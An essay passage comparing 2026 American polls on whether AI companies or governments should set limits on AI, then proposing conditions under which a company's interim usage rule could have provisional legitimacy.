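Pollsters asked Americans several times in 2026 who should set limits on AI, and the answers seem to conflict. Morning Consult conducted its *Flash Survey* (2026) for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, two days before the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic expired. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) followed in March. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) came days after the government forced Fable 5 off the market.

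| Survey | Sample | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, 25 February | 1,976 adults | Whether AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, or have to give the military full access | Allowed to restrict 53%, full access 29% |
| Change Research, 8–12 March | 1,541 registered voters | What should happen if a company does not want the military to use its AI for certain purposes | Company decides 42%, compromise 23%, military may use it 17% |
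| Verasight, 18–19 June | 1,690 adults | Who should "generally have the final say" in AI safety disputes between the government and companies | Government 49%, companies 15%, not sure 35% |

The wording explains much of the difference. The first two questions described a company refusing a military use, and Morning Consult's named two frightening uses. Verasight asked about safety disputes in general and included an argument for the companies, that they understand the technology better, but none for the government. A person can consistently believe that a company may refuse to help with surveillance and that a government may stop the company from selling something dangerous. In each survey, the most popular answer was the one more likely to restrict AI. Respondents may have been expressing caution about AI more than a view about who should govern it.

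Party loyalty mattered as well. In the Change Research survey, 78% of Democrats sided with Anthropic against Defence Secretary Hegseth, compared with 14% of Republicans. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to effectively regulate AI rose from 54% in 2024, under President Biden, to 74% in February 2026, under President Trump, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. The parties differed far less on Verasight's general question, where 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans chose the government, according to *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

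Few people trust companies to decide alone. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025 and found that 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. AI companies had the lowest figure of any institution on the list. Morning Consult also found more trust in an independent scientific or ethics board (22%), a kind of body that hardly exists yet, than in AI companies or the military (14% each).

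Even clear majority approval would not settle who was entitled to decide. If 90% of Canadians approved of OpenAI's threshold for calling the police, OpenAI could still reverse its choice next week, and a poll would give them no way to stop it. A government keeps its right to make law while its policies are unpopular because voters gave it that right for a fixed time and can take it back. People may also have barely formed the opinions they give in polls. In February, 56% of Morning Consult's respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute with the Pentagon. The respondents in all of these surveys were Americans, though the rules affect people in most of the world.

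### Provisional legitimacy

Since a developer often has to decide before any public authority will, it may be more useful to ask when an interim rule is defensible. A passer-by who directs traffic after a crash has no official authority. Drivers still have good reason to follow her signals, provided that she deals only with the blocked junction, does not wave her friends through first and steps aside when the police arrive. A company's rule might have provisional legitimacy of this kind under similar conditions:

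- The company publishes the rule and its reasons, including the evidence against it.
- The rule covers only the danger that made it urgent.
- It expires on a set date unless someone outside the company agrees that it is still needed.
- People it affects can challenge it, whether or not they are customers.
- The company gives way when a legislature or court decides the matter, and does not lobby to keep the gap open.

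Amazon's pause on police use of its facial recognition at first met several of these conditions, but the company later removed the end date. The scientists' pause on recombinant DNA experiments met them better, because it ended in public guidelines. Anthropic's list of Glasswing partners had an urgent purpose, but it had no expiry date and no way for those left out to challenge it.

The Amazon case suggests that a temporary rule easily becomes permanent when the company that wrote it decides whether to renew it. Giving that decision to an outside body would help, if a suitable one existed. Expiry dates can also be dangerous, since a safeguard against biological weapons should not lapse because Congress was busy. Permissions and restrictions have different effects, so they could expire differently. A permission that endangers people outside the company should lapse unless someone renews it,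 while a restriction that protects them could continue during the review.

Deferring to later law also causes problems. Some governments would order a company to make its chatbot report dissidents, so a company should not promise to obey whatever a state enacts. It could instead promise to accept legal limits on its own power, and to leave a market openly if it cannot in good conscience comply. In a democracy, the more likely problem is that the company helps write the law it promises to defer to. The ban on lobbying to keep the regulatory gap open would not cover this, and a complete ban on lobbying would deprive legislators of information they need.

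A respectable interim rule may also make legislators less inclined to replace it. The economics of self-regulation predicts that companies can profit from this even if they keep every promise. Setting the rule to expire soon puts some pressure on a legislature, but only if voters would notice that the rule was gone.

Abiri's deepest objection is that none of these conditions supplies public authorisation. Published reasons, narrow scope and appeals are fair procedures, and urgency justifies a rule by its good results. A defender of provisional legitimacy should probably concede this and make a weaker claim. The conditions can show that a company was justified in acting for the time being, but they do not give it a right to be obeyed. A security researcher whom Anthropic turned away does no wrong by using another developer's model, and a legislature need not defer to the company's rule when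 it writes its own.
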